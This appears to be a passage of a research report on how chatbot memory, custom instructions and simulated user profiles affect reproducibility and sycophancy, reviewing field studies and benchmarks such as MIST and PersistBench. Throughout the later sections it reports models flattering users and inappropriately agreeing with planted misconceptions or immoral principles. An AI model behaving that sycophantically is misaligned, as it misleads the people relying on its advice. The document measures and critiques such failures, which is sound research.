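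Readers who want to test a report can continue a shared conversation, which creates a private copy in their own account. The copy presumably uses their own custom instructions and memories, since those normally apply to chats in that account, so they would be testing the same conversation with a different personal context.

The evidence may also disappear. A link stops working if its creator deletes the link, the conversation or the account.

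A shared project comes closer to giving two people the same conditions. Every member can see its chats, files and instructions, and ChatGPT does not use any member's custom instructions or memories from outside the project. The meal-kit user could put her plan in a shared project and invite a tester, even with a free account. She would have to add any relevant memories to the project as text. The runs could affect one another, because ChatGPT can refer to other chats in the same project.

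### What the data export contains

A user can also download her data. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a ZIP file with her "chat history and other relevant account data". Free, Go, Plus and Pro users and some education users can request it in their settings, but Business and Enterprise users cannot. The file can take up to seven days to arrive.

**Conversations.** The export contains the user's remaining conversations, with details that a screenshot lacks. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on data from 300 users, reports that the records include each message's creation time and the model used. *ChatGPT Export Format*, an unofficial guide to the files, adds that when a user edits an earlier message, the conversation keeps the separate branches. An export could therefore show that a posted exchange was the fifth attempt at a question. Deleted chats are missing,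 and OpenAI says an export cannot restore them.

The records can also contain the results of tool use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses data that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek obtained under the GDPR and donated. The logs included the searches each chatbot made, the results it received and the pages it cited. These logs could help a tester reconstruct a reply that depended on a web search, even if the same search now returns different pages.

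OpenAI confirms that the export includes custom instructions, and says that earlier versions continue to appear in the chat history after the user changes them. It does not say whether the export preserves those versions with their conversations. If the export does, the meal-kit user could recover the exact instructions that applied in March.

OpenAI's export page does not mention saved memories, but past exports have contained the messages ChatGPT used to save them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports such messages in a set of ordinary exports collected in February 2026 from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

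These messages record individual changes to the memories, not everything the account currently holds. This can help with reproduction, because each change belongs to a dated conversation, so a tester could estimate which saved memories existed when the disputed reply appeared. The estimate would miss memories whose original chats the user had deleted, and probably any changes she had made in her settings.

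It is undocumented whether the export includes the synthesized memory summary or the text that ChatGPT inserts into the model's input at each turn. The file lists in *Bowling with ChatGPT* and *ChatGPT Export Format* include no memory file, but they may not match current exports. The first covers data collected before the June 2026 memory system, and the second describes a conversation viewer that OpenAI has since replaced. The newer system also works outside the chat, so it may change a memory without leaving a message in the conversation. Users can check their own exports in OpenAI's current viewer, which explains the files in each one.

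An export does not let anyone recreate the account. OpenAI says that uploading exported conversations to another account does not transfer custom instructions or memories.

The table below covers ChatGPT. "Undocumented" means that OpenAI's help pages on these functions do not answer the question.

| Personal context | Can the user see it? | Can the user switch it off? | Is it in the export? | Does a shared link carry it? |
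|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tone settings | Yes | The user can restore the defaults | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Saved memories | Yes, on accounts with a list | Yes | Undocumented; exports from February 2026 contained the messages that saved them | No |
| Chat-history memory | Partly, through the summary and Sources | Yes | Undocumented; the remaining chats are included | No |
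| Files and connected apps | Partly, through Library, app settings and Sources | Yes, by deleting files or disconnecting apps | Uploaded files can be; app content is undocumented | Only files in the shared chat |
| Project context | Instructions, files and chats, but no memory list | Yes, by using a chat outside the project | Undocumented for instructions | No |
| Safety summaries | Undocumented | No | Undocumented | Undocumented |
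| Age estimate | An email reports a move to the teen version | Yes, by verifying age | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Full text inserted at each turn | No complete display | Only in part | Undocumented | Undocumented |

### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic has promised a fuller view of Claude's memory than OpenAI offers of ChatGPT's. When it launched stored memory in September 2025, it said that users could see "exactly what Claude remembers" in their settings and edit it. That promise concerned the older daily summary. If the newer topic files are equally visible, a user could copy them before a test and know fairly well what Claude had stored, but wouldn't necessarily know which parts the model received for a given reply.

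Claude's searches of past chats appear on screen, and its conversation data can also record web searches. Amani and colleagues' dataset of 9,267 conversations from 102 Claude users included 1,696 exchanges that involved a web search.

Gemini's controls depend more on which apps a user has connected. She can disconnect Gmail or Photos, but Google warns that changes may take days to affect answers, so a comparison made right away is unreliable. Google's *Export Gemini data* lists the user's prompts and Gemini's draft responses, but not the emails or photos Gemini used, so the export might contain a personalized answer without the information behind it.

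Google's export may include useful information that a shared conversation lacks. According to the same undated page, Gemini writes three drafts for each prompt and displays only one by default, but the export includes all three. If one draft praised the meal-kit plan and the other two warned about the loss, the user would know that the praise was partly due to chance. Three drafts are far too few to estimate how often Gemini would praise the plan, but they come from the original conversation, which a later test cannot repeat.

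### When users say they changed nothing

A person who reports a sudden change in a chatbot's behavior may say that she changed nothing in her account. Even if that is true, her personal context may have changed without her noticing.

In the field study by Wang and colleagues, 68 percent of the ChatGPT users did not know about memory banks, the product's lists of saved memories. Even among participants whose memory banks contained something, 55 percent were unaware of them. OpenAI says that ChatGPT notifies users when it saves or updates a memory, but such notices evidently don't ensure that users know about memory banks.

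The researchers recruited paid participants, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, so the sample does not represent all ChatGPT users. Recruitment took place in spring 2025, and awareness may have risen since. Still, the result is high enough that a tester should not assume a user knows whether her account has stored memories.

It adds to the problem that ChatGPT created more than 95 percent of the memories in Zaman and Hoque's data without an explicit request from the user. Dash and colleagues had found a similar share, 96 percent, but Zaman and Hoque searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. Untranslated or misspelled requests are therefore unlikely to explain most of the earlier result.

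If a user says "I changed nothing", that is useful evidence that she did not edit her custom instructions or switch a setting, but ChatGPT could still have added a memory last week.

Asking a user to review her stored memories can lead her to change them. After participants in Wang and colleagues' study reviewed their memory banks, 23 percent wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36 percent said they might. A tester who needs the original memories should ask the user to copy them before editing anything.

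## How much answers differ from one user to another

Many users don't know what information their accounts have stored about them, but this matters to a tester only if it changes the answers. Wang and colleagues tried to measure the change by putting the same questions to 800 people's own chatbot accounts and to the underlying models without user information. They released the study in September 2025, and the journal *Patterns* published it that December as an opinion piece, *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*. They argue that people who test only the underlying model can misjudge how it will behave for real users.

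### Eight hundred accounts and thirteen questions

The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States for a field evaluation, a test run through real users' own logged-in accounts. Each participant pasted in 13 questions, each in a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey. For comparison, the researchers ran an offline evaluation, sending the questions repeatedly to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through an API, with no user information and a temperature of 1. Participants used the same two models in their apps.

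Nine of the questions asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as haircuts, movies, restaurants and credit cards. Two others came from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a test of basic moral judgment. One MMLU question asked how blood pressure in a capillary in the neck compares with that in a capillary in the knee. One ETHICS question asked whether a teacher may skip the Friday spelling test because the students played soccer at recess.

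To compare the recommendations, the researchers took 100 answers from each condition, or 500 recommendations per question. They counted the different options, calculated how often the five most popular ones appeared, and computed the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of spread:

H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of all recommendations that went to option i. If all 100 answers list the same five movies, the entropy is ln 5, or about 1.61. If all 500 recommendations are different, it is ln 500, or about 6.21.

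Answers from real accounts varied more than offline answers on all nine questions and all three measures. For example, offline answers to "What are some companies I might like?" included Tesla 93 percent of the time and Patagonia 91 percent of the time, compared with 35 and 37 percent for real accounts.

The knowledge questions also produced a wider spread of answers in the field. On one MMLU question, participants received all four possible answers, including some that never appeared offline. The ETHICS questions offer only two choices, so differences in spread are harder to judge.

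These results don't show how much answers vary on a typical question. The researchers chose four benchmark questions whose answers already varied offline, because questions with obvious answers would have told them little. The recommendation questions invite a personal answer, since naming companies a stranger "might like" requires guessing. The answer to whether to sell a $14 meal kit for $10 should depend much less on who asks.

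Answers hardly varied even for some recommendation questions. *Personalization Double Binds* (Wang et al.), which appears to draw on the same participants, reports that 378 of 387 usable ChatGPT answers about what to cook for dinner included both Italian and Mexican food. ChatGPT suggested Chinese food to only three people and Vietnamese food to one.

### Benchmark scores for simulated users

Asking 800 people to sit a full benchmark would have cost too much, so the researchers used simulated users. A simulated user is an invented profile or history that a tester gives to a model to imitate personalization. Wang and colleagues built three kinds:

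- **History** placed a randomly chosen conversation before the question. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs, and had more than four turns.
- **Retrieval** also used WildChat, but picked the conversations most similar to the question from about 478,000 in English.
- **Profile** gave the model a short description of the user, followed by five personal statements such as "I have eight grandchildren."

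They then gave 514 MMLU questions to ten History users and ten Profile users. The scores varied more across these users than across repeated offline runs. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, every simulated user's score was also below the model's lowest offline score.

Wang and colleagues compare this variation with HELM Lite, a public ranking of models. The top two models on its MMLU ranking were 0.6 percentage points apart, at 80.9 and 80.3 percent, and the first and fifth were 3.7 points apart. Scores for simulated users varied by about that much, and the researchers conclude that personalization could completely reorder the ranking.

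The researchers did not have enough evidence for that conclusion. A ranking changes only if the same context affects models differently. If an old conversation about gardening lowers every model's score by three points, the order stays the same. The researchers tested two models, so they could not show how the order of the top five would have changed.

The lower Gemini scores may also have little to do with who the user is. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models did worse on benchmarks in longer conversations. Every question from a History user follows a long, irrelevant conversation, so the length alone could explain part of the drop. A better control would be an equally long text with nothing about a person in it.

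Simulated users sometimes got an answer that none of ten offline runs had produced. For GPT-4o mini, this happened on 23 percent of the questions with History users and 13 percent with Profile users. For Gemini, the figures were 25 and 22 percent.

Chance would produce some of these new answers. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 5 percent of the time, whether or not it has a user's history. The probability that this answer is missing from ten offline runs but appears at least once in ten other runs is (0.95)¹⁰ × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 24 percent. Some questions have no such rare answer, so chance may not explain the whole result. A second batch of ten offline runs would have shown how much chance explains.

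### What else differed between the apps and the models

The participants' apps differed from the researchers' API calls in more than personal context. The developer's hidden instructions, the tools, the sampling settings and the exact model version may also have differed, and the participants' answers came in on different days. Any of these differences could change the recommendations, even for someone with a new account.

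Answers can differ because of a user's location. The researchers asked participants whether the recommended restaurants were near them. Excluding answers that listed only chains, 59 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 81 percent of Gemini's were local. The apps evidently had some information about users' locations that the offline models lacked. An app could get this from the internet connection, without memory of earlier chats.

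The answers about dating apps are harder to interpret. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 participants. Through the API, GPT-4o mini never suggested Grindr or any other app for a specific group. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that ChatGPT was personalizing its answers at least a little.

But only 2 of those 60 people identified as queer men. ChatGPT suggested an app aimed at queer people to 14 of its 77 queer users, or 18 percent. Even if all 14 suggestions were for Grindr, ChatGPT also suggested it to at least 46 other people, about 14 percent of the remaining participants. If ChatGPT used information about sexual orientation, it used it very badly. The product's hidden instructions or settings would explain the pattern at least as well.

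The study also changed some participants' personal context. The survey asked ChatGPT users to switch memory on and invited those without custom instructions to write some, so some accounts may have been more personalized during the study than before it. But only 238 of the 400 ChatGPT users had any saved memories, so any personalization in the other 162 users' answers must have come from something else, such as custom instructions or location. The researchers don't compare how much answers varied within each of these two groups, which would have been a useful check on the role of saved memories.

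Some participants did not start a new chat for each question, as they were supposed to. The researchers asked participants for shared links to three of their ChatGPT conversations and examined a random sample of 50 links. Fifteen did not work and three led to a different question. Of the other 32, four contained earlier conversation, so those users' answers may reflect what they had already typed in the chat rather than anything in their accounts.

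About half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out. Some said they were reluctant to create an account or log in, and others found the chatbots slow. Those who finished may have been more comfortable with chatbots, and perhaps had more history saved in their accounts.

The best evidence of personalization comes from comparing users of the same app, because they received the same product. Wang and colleagues tested 22 preregistered hypotheses about differences by race and gender. For each question, they measured how much two groups' recommendations differed, then shuffled the participants between the groups 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce a difference as large. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

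Haircuts were the clearest exception. Both chatbots gave men and women different suggestions, and ChatGPT's hidden instructions can't explain why its male and female users got different answers to the same question. Something in the input must have indicated gender, perhaps a name or a saved memory. Gemini also tended to recommend credit cards with slightly higher annual fees and neighborhoods with slightly higher incomes to men than to women, although the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

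The haircut result can therefore be attributed to personalization, as can the local restaurants if using location counts as personalization. It is unknown how much of the drop in Tesla recommendations from 93 to 35 percent personalization explains. Asking participants to repeat the question in the same app with personalization switched off could have narrowed this down.

### Variation within and between users

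Two people's answers may also differ by chance, even if their accounts have no effect. The law of total variance splits the variation in answers into a part due to accounts and a part due to chance.

Let Y be 1 if the chatbot endorses a plan like the meal-kit business and 0 if it does not, and let U be the user who asks. Then:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | U)] + Var(E[Y | U])

The first term on the right is the within-user variance, the average variation a person would see by asking repeatedly from one account. The second is the between-user variance, which measures how much users' rates of endorsement differ. A behavior that occurs with probability p has variance p(1 − p).

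Suppose half of users get an endorsement 10 percent of the time and the other half get one 50 percent of the time. The overall rate is 30 percent, so the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in the first group and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second, so the average within-user variance is 0.17. Each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.2, so the between-user variance is 0.2² = 0.04, which accounts for the rest of the total.

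In this example, fivefold differences between accounts produce about a fifth of the total variance, so most of the variation would remain if everyone had the same account.

A researcher who collects one answer per user can't discover any of this. She would see endorsements in about 30 percent of the answers, but she would see the same thing if every user had a 30 percent chance, or if 30 percent of users always got an endorsement and the rest never did. A second answer from each user would distinguish these populations:

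| Hypothetical population | Between-user variance | Within-user variance | Endorsed when asked once | Endorsed both times when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every user has a 30% chance | 0 | 0.21 | 30% | 9% |
| Half have a 10% chance, half a 50% chance | 0.04 | 0.17 | 30% | 13% |
| 30% always get an endorsement, 70% never do | 0.21 | 0 | 30% | 30% |

Among 400 users, we would expect 36 to get two endorsements in the first population, 52 in the second and 120 in the third. Chance would usually change the first two figures by only six or seven, so even two answers per person would help distinguish these populations.

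More generally, if each user asks n times, the variance of the users' observed rates is:

between-user variance + within-user variance / n

With one question each, this is the total, 0.21 in the example. At 20 questions each, the within-user part shrinks from 0.17 to 0.0085, and most of what remains comes from real differences between accounts. The calculation assumes that asking does not change the account, so the runs should not create new memories.

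The participants in Wang and colleagues' study asked each of the 13 questions once, so the data can't show how much of the spread comes from differences between users. The Tesla result could mean that some accounts nearly always get Tesla and others almost never do, or that the app recommends Tesla to everyone about 35 percent of the time.

Using the offline runs to estimate the within-user variance doesn't solve this. At a rate of 93 percent, the offline variance for Tesla is 0.93 × 0.07, or about 0.07, compared with about 0.23 in the field. Subtracting the offline variance from the field variance would attribute most of the field variance to differences between users. But if the app's instructions lower everyone's rate to 35 percent, the within-user variance in the app is 0.23, and differences between users account for none of the field variance.

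The same problem affects a measure in *Personalization Double Binds*, which counts a recommendation as personalized if it falls outside the five most common ones for that question. By this measure, a model that chose movies at random for everyone would look highly personalized. The finding that chatbots usually personalize more than people want may therefore partly reflect chance.

### Studies with repeated runs

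Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* describes a later study by Rand Fishkin of SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that tracks AI answers. Hundreds of volunteers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search for brand recommendations. The chance that ChatGPT or Google would return the same list of brands in two runs of the same prompt was less than 1 in 100.

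Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools* reports that the research involved 600 volunteers and has not been peer reviewed. They asked a dozen questions and collected 2,961 answers, or about five per volunteer. That is few for a dozen questions and three products, and the headline figure pools everyone's answers, so it can't show whether two lists differed because different people asked or because the chatbot was asked twice. The measure is also strict, since it counts two lists as different even if they share all but one brand.

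*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measures differences between respondents separately from differences between one respondent's repeated answers, though its respondents are simulated. GPT-5-mini answered survey questions in the role of various invented people, more than once for each. The repeated runs are meant to show what share of the total variance comes from asking the same respondent again. The paper also reports that the assigned role predicts a large part of the answers.

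That finding doesn't apply to chatbot users. A model is supposed to give different answers when it plays a retired farmer and then a young lawyer, but it has much less reason to when it advises a farmer and a lawyer on the same business plan. The method is still useful and would work equally well with real accounts.

### Simulated users and real ones

Researchers often simulate users because recruiting real ones is slow and expensive. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (OpenAI, 2024), for example, examines users' names as a possible source of discrimination, since a name can suggest a person's gender or race. Names are convenient to vary because a tester can change them without changing the question, and real accounts often contain them.

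Later researchers have stated a user's identity in the prompt. Wang and colleagues repeated two such methods on the models from their field study. One adds a sentence such as "My name is Emily Miller." The other tells the model to keep in mind that the user is, for example, Black or a woman.

The second method produced extreme results. GPT-4o mini recommended the movie *Little Women* to every simulated woman and no simulated man, and *Mad Max: Fury Road* to 98 percent of the men and none of the women. It recommended *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and 6 percent of the simulated White users. ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to only one of the 400 real users, half of whom were Black.

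The wording probably explains much of this gap. A user who writes "keep in mind that I am Black" seems to be asking for an answer that takes race into account. A real user's account may not mention race, or may mention it in only one of dozens of notes. The experiment is useful for finding stereotypes that appear when a tester draws attention to identity, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users receive them.

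In the main study, simulated History and Retrieval users got less varied recommendations than real users did. Simulated Profile users came closest to real users, but the answers they got were often more varied. Wang and colleagues consider profiles promising if researchers can match them to real users.

Matching the amount of variation would not be enough, because invented profiles could produce the same entropy as 400 real accounts even if people got the wrong recommendations. The profiles in this study also combined descriptions from two unrelated collections. The paper's samples include a description of a mayor and the statement "I'm retired", so a single simulated user could have been both a mayor and retired.

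The overshoot also weakens Wang and colleagues' suggestion that real personalization would make benchmark scores vary at least roughly as much as they did across simulated users. If profiles can make recommendations vary more than real accounts do, they might also exaggerate the variation in benchmark scores.

Newer studies simulate a user's stored memories rather than the user's identity. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tests whether stored memories change the sources an AI agent cites about American politics when the question and available search results stay the same. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* covers 13 models and finds that profiles and retrieved memories worsen several biases, including sycophancy, irrelevant personalization and a tendency to limit suggestions to what fits the user's known preferences.

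If memory does narrow suggestions in real accounts, it could make each user's answers more consistent but different users' answers less alike. A user who asked the same question five times would then get similar answers and might reasonably assume that the model generally answers that way, even though another user's account would give different answers just as consistently.

Wang and colleagues want developers to give researchers anonymized user profiles, or synthetic ones with the same statistical patterns, so that simulations can be more realistic. They also ask developers to explain how personalization works, because even with an accurate profile, a tester can't simulate an account well without knowing how the product would present that profile to the model. Until then, researchers can partly check simulations against the team's field data, but those data cover GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0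 Flash in the spring of 2025, before OpenAI and Google rebuilt their memory systems.

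## Whether stored context makes a model more agreeable

Even if the meal-kit user's account holds notes about her hopes for the business, they could have produced the praise only if personal context makes models more sycophantic. A sycophantic model tends to agree with, flatter or mirror a user where an accurate or neutral answer would not. Most tests of sycophancy use short exchanges with no history. In a common one, the tester replies "Are you sure?" to a correct answer and checks whether the model changes it. Such a test can't detect agreement that appears only when the model knows something about the user.

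Sycophancy is probably the best-measured of the behaviors that stored context might affect. The evidence comes from four experiments published in 2026, since the field study of 800 accounts compared recommendations rather than agreement.

### Two weeks of real conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 38 students at American colleges. For two weeks, the students used a chatbot on the researchers' website in place of their usual one. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, and the average conversation reached about 34,000 tokens.

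The researchers distinguish agreement sycophancy, in which a model is overly agreeable or flattering, from perspective sycophancy, in which it presents a subject from the user's point of view, perhaps without endorsing anything the user said.

To measure agreement, the researchers took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose stories where readers had decided that the poster did. ChatGPT was used to rewrite each story as a short question. In one, a traveler with a European visa spends a 17-hour layover in a free hotel while a friend without a visa has to stay in the airport.

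Five models answered these questions with no context and with three kinds of context: a student's own chats, a memory profile of up to 20 sentences about the student's personality distilled from those chats, and a set of unrelated chats of the same length from a collection of ChatGPT-generated conversations. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply suggested that the asker had done anything wrong. Replies that did not were counted as sycophantic.

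The table shows how often this happened without context and how many percentage points each kind of context added or removed. "ns" marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Model | No context | Unrelated chats | Student's own chats | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1 (ns) | +2 (ns) | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
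| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5 (ns) | +3 (ns) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6 (ns) |

These changes are in percentage points, although Jain and colleagues write them with percent signs, as in "+45%". They come from a linear regression in which each reply is scored 0 or 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate therefore rose from 30 percent to roughly 75 percent, whereas a 45 percent relative increase would have raised it only to about 44 percent.

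The regression also has separate terms for men and for liberals, so the figures strictly describe students who were neither. Averaging over all 38 students lowers Gemini's increase with a memory profile to about 42 points and raises GPT 5.1's from 3 to about 6. A second regression in the paper's appendix analyzes all the kinds of context together. It also gives GPT 5.1 an increase of about 6 points, and there the increase is statistically significant. GPT 5.1 was affected much less than Gemini or Claude, but the study doesn't rule out an effect.

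The large effect of memory profiles may come partly from the instructions that accompanied them. The prompt told the model to use the user's personality traits when responding, while the students' raw chats came with no such instruction. The researchers suggest that instructions to personalize may matter more than the information about the user. Pairing each student with someone else's profile, under the same instructions, would have helped separate the two effects.

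Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. Three models became more agreeable after unrelated chats, and for GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini the increase was close to the one from the students' own chats. If a model praises the meal-kit plan at the end of a long conversation, the length could be partly responsible. But GPT 5.1 became less agreeable after the same kind of chats, so testers can't assume that long conversations always make a model more agreeable. The Llama 4 Scout results are the least reliable, because that model produced nonsense after 55 percent of the unrelated chats and 38 percent of the students' chats, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

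The rates without context should also be treated with some caution. Reddit's readers judged the original stories, not the rewritten versions, which are much shorter and turn romantic partners into friends. In one, a person asks a friend to stop having guests over until 7 p.m. once or twice a week, and a fair reader might see nothing wrong with the request. The judge model also disagreed with the majority of human annotators on about 18 percent of a sample of 300 replies. These problems affect the absolute rates more than the differences between conditions, since every condition used the same ten questions and the same judge.

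The test of perspective sycophancy covered ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each proposed one policy per topic, with and without a student's chats, and the students rated how closely each reply matched their own views on a four-point scale. The chats alone made no significant difference. But the more accurately a model inferred a student's politics from the chats, the better its replies matched the student's views. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.25 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini when the model inferred a student's politics very accurately than when it could not infer them at all.

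Students gave the two replies different ratings 48 percent of the time. Some of these differences probably came from chance, and the study has no pairs of context-free replies that would show how many.

### The right user's profile and the wrong one

A profile might make a model more agreeable because it describes the particular user, or simply because the prompt describes somebody. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested the two possibilities separately on 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented user when it shouldn't.

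The study also labeled the claim in each message in advance. Agreeing with a correct claim is accurate, so the study counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model should have corrected or qualified what the user said. The automated grader matched the majority human label in 92 percent of the 299 examples checked.

When the researchers put the matching user's profile directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. Another user's profile had little effect, so the presence of a profile alone doesn't explain the increase. The researchers wrote each message with one invented user in mind, which probably made the matching profile more relevant to the claim. For example, a note that the meal-kit user has staked her savings on the business would be more relevant to her question than a note about someone else's gardening.

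Earlier conversations had a smaller effect. About 32,000 tokens of conversation with an invented user, without any profile, raised inappropriate agreement by roughly 2 points, even when the message came from a different user. The same amount of unrelated science, mathematics and coding text lowered it by 1.5 points. Personal conversation therefore seems to have some effect apart from what it reveals about the person asking.

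The profile also mattered less when a long conversation separated it from the message. The profile added 3.9 points after the unrelated technical text and 1.8 points after the matching user's own conversation, compared with the same conversations without a profile. If chat products behave the same way, a stored profile would influence the first reply in a chat more than a much later one.

All 14 models became more agreeable with the matching profile. The increase averaged 7 points but varied widely, from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

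The wording of the message mattered more than the profile. Without any personalization, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from users who signaled little openness to disagreement, and with 14 percent from users who signaled a lot. This 20-point gap is nearly three times the average effect of a matching profile. A tester should check whether the meal-kit user's own message made disagreement unwelcome before looking for hidden memories.

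The technical text reduced agreement here, while unrelated chats increased it in three of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two experiments used different text, mostly different models and different definitions of sycophancy. But irrelevant context has no single predictable effect, so a tester who adds filler text as a control should try more than one kind.

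### What a memory leaves out

The profiles in that study were invented, whereas a product has to extract its memories from conversations and can lose information in the process. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) studies this step with a benchmark called MIST, which tests Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial memory services that developers can connect to a language model.

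MIST starts with 598 existing questions about science, medicine and morality that have accepted answers. For each science or medical question, a model generates a misconception that would lead a person to a particular wrong answer. For each moral question, it generates a principle that could lead someone to endorse the immoral action. Two models then simulate a short conversation in which the user expresses this belief to an assistant. The model being tested then gets the original question alone, after the full conversation, or with the memories that one of the services extracted from the conversation.

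The main measure looks only at questions that the model answered correctly without context:

sycophancy rate = P(the planted wrong answer | a correct answer without context)

The table gives the results for GPT-5.2, averaged over five runs.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, asked again | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
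| Zep memories | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| MemOS memories | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Mem0 memories | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The first row shows how often the model switched to the wrong answer by chance, a check that several of the studies above lack. On moral questions, extracted memories had a far larger effect than the conversation they came from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. Its rate was 1.6 percent after the full conversation and 40.2 percent with Mem0.

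The researchers attribute much of this to what the services store. Mem0 stored an average of 1.3 memories for each moral question, totaling about 47 tokens. A note that short can record the user's belief but leave out the assistant's objection. When the simulated assistant criticized the user's belief instead of supporting it, Mem0's rate hardly changed, from 43.7 to 42.1 percent. Zep's fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent, which suggests that Zep keeps more of what the assistant said. If the user then admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9 percent.

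To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the memories with the full conversation and kept the surrounding prompt the same. With a minimal prompt, the rate on moral questions was 27.7 percent with memories and 12.6 percent with the full text. Presenting the full conversation as if it were a set of memories raised the rate from 12.6 to 21.4 percent. Extraction is therefore a major cause, but the prompt also has an effect, which supports the suspicion that Jain and colleagues' instructions contributed to the large increases they found.

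Changing what Mem0 stored also helped. Including the assistant's messages cut its rate on moral questions from 41 to about 20 percent, and replacing the extracted memories with a summary of both sides of the conversation cut it to about 13 percent. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions cut it only to 26.5 percent.

Memories can also improve answers. When the simulated user held the correct view, memories from Mem0 and MemOS led models to correct about 87 percent of their initially wrong answers to moral questions, though there were few such answers. Models seem to follow the content of a memory whether or not it is true.

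The effect on science and medical questions was small, at 2 or 3 percentage points for GPT-5.2. One possible reason is that a model may treat a remembered moral principle as a standard the user wants it to apply, whereas a mistaken belief about chemistry is an error. Advice about a business plan involves both facts and the user's values. The $4 loss on each kit is a matter of arithmetic, but whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on the user's goals.

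MIST did not test ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's 2025 list of recent conversations also left out the assistant's replies. MIST makes it more plausible that this omission could lead to unwarranted praise, but doesn't show how often that happens. Its memories come from one short conversation about a single mistaken belief, while a real account may hold dozens of notes on other subjects.

### Cases chosen because models fail

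*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rates. Each of the benchmark's 500 cases combines a list of stored memories with a question. In 200 cases, the memories contain a belief or personal trait that should not affect an objective answer. Another 200 test cross-domain leakage, where a memory from one part of a user's life affects an answer about something unrelated. The remaining 100 check whether models use memories when they should, since a model could avoid the other two failures by ignoring every memory.

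Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53 percent for leakage and nearly 98 percent for sycophancy (the paper's abstract gives 97). The sycophancy figure is not the rate at which chatbots with memory flatter people.

One reason is how the researchers counted failures. Each model answered each leakage and sycophancy case three times, and a single bad reply was enough to fail the case. If a model gives a bad reply with probability p, independently each time, the chance of at least one in three tries is:

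1 − (1 − p)³

A 25 percent chance of failure per reply becomes a 58 percent chance of failing the case. The paper's appendix also gives rates for one reply per case, with medians of 28 percent for leakage and 87 percent for sycophancy. These figures are more useful for estimating how a single reply in an ordinary chat might turn out.

The more important reason is how the researchers chose the cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote some memories and a question, three other models answered, and a judge model scored how badly they failed. A search program then produced variations, focusing on the versions that caused worse failures. The researchers tested the cases that caused the worst failures on more models, added memories to make the profiles realistic, and had people discard unnatural cases. In a comparison on five models, the extra testing stage made the leakage cases 15 percentage points harder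 on average.

This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, much as a car maker tests brakes on ice. But it can't show how often drivers meet ice. The overall effect of memory in ordinary use would depend on two quantities:

added failures = share of chats where a memory matters × (failure rate with it − failure rate without it)

If, as a hypothetical example, such a memory matters in 1 chat out of 100 and raises the failure rate in those chats from 30 to 90 percent, it adds 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. None of the four studies measured the share of chats in which such a memory matters. Pulipaka and colleagues say that their sycophancy cases approximate the risk in deployed products, but the cases came from a search that rewards failure, so they are weak support for that claim.

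The benchmark is better evidence that memories can cause sycophancy in the selected cases. When the researchers removed the memories and asked five models the same questions, the average failure rate fell to about 30 percent. When they replaced the memories with ones from other cases, failure rates across the tested models fell from 59–100 percent to 6–42 percent. Some of that drop is expected, because the search had selected combinations that worked well together and almost any change would weaken them, but the drop is probably too large and consistent for this to explain all of it.

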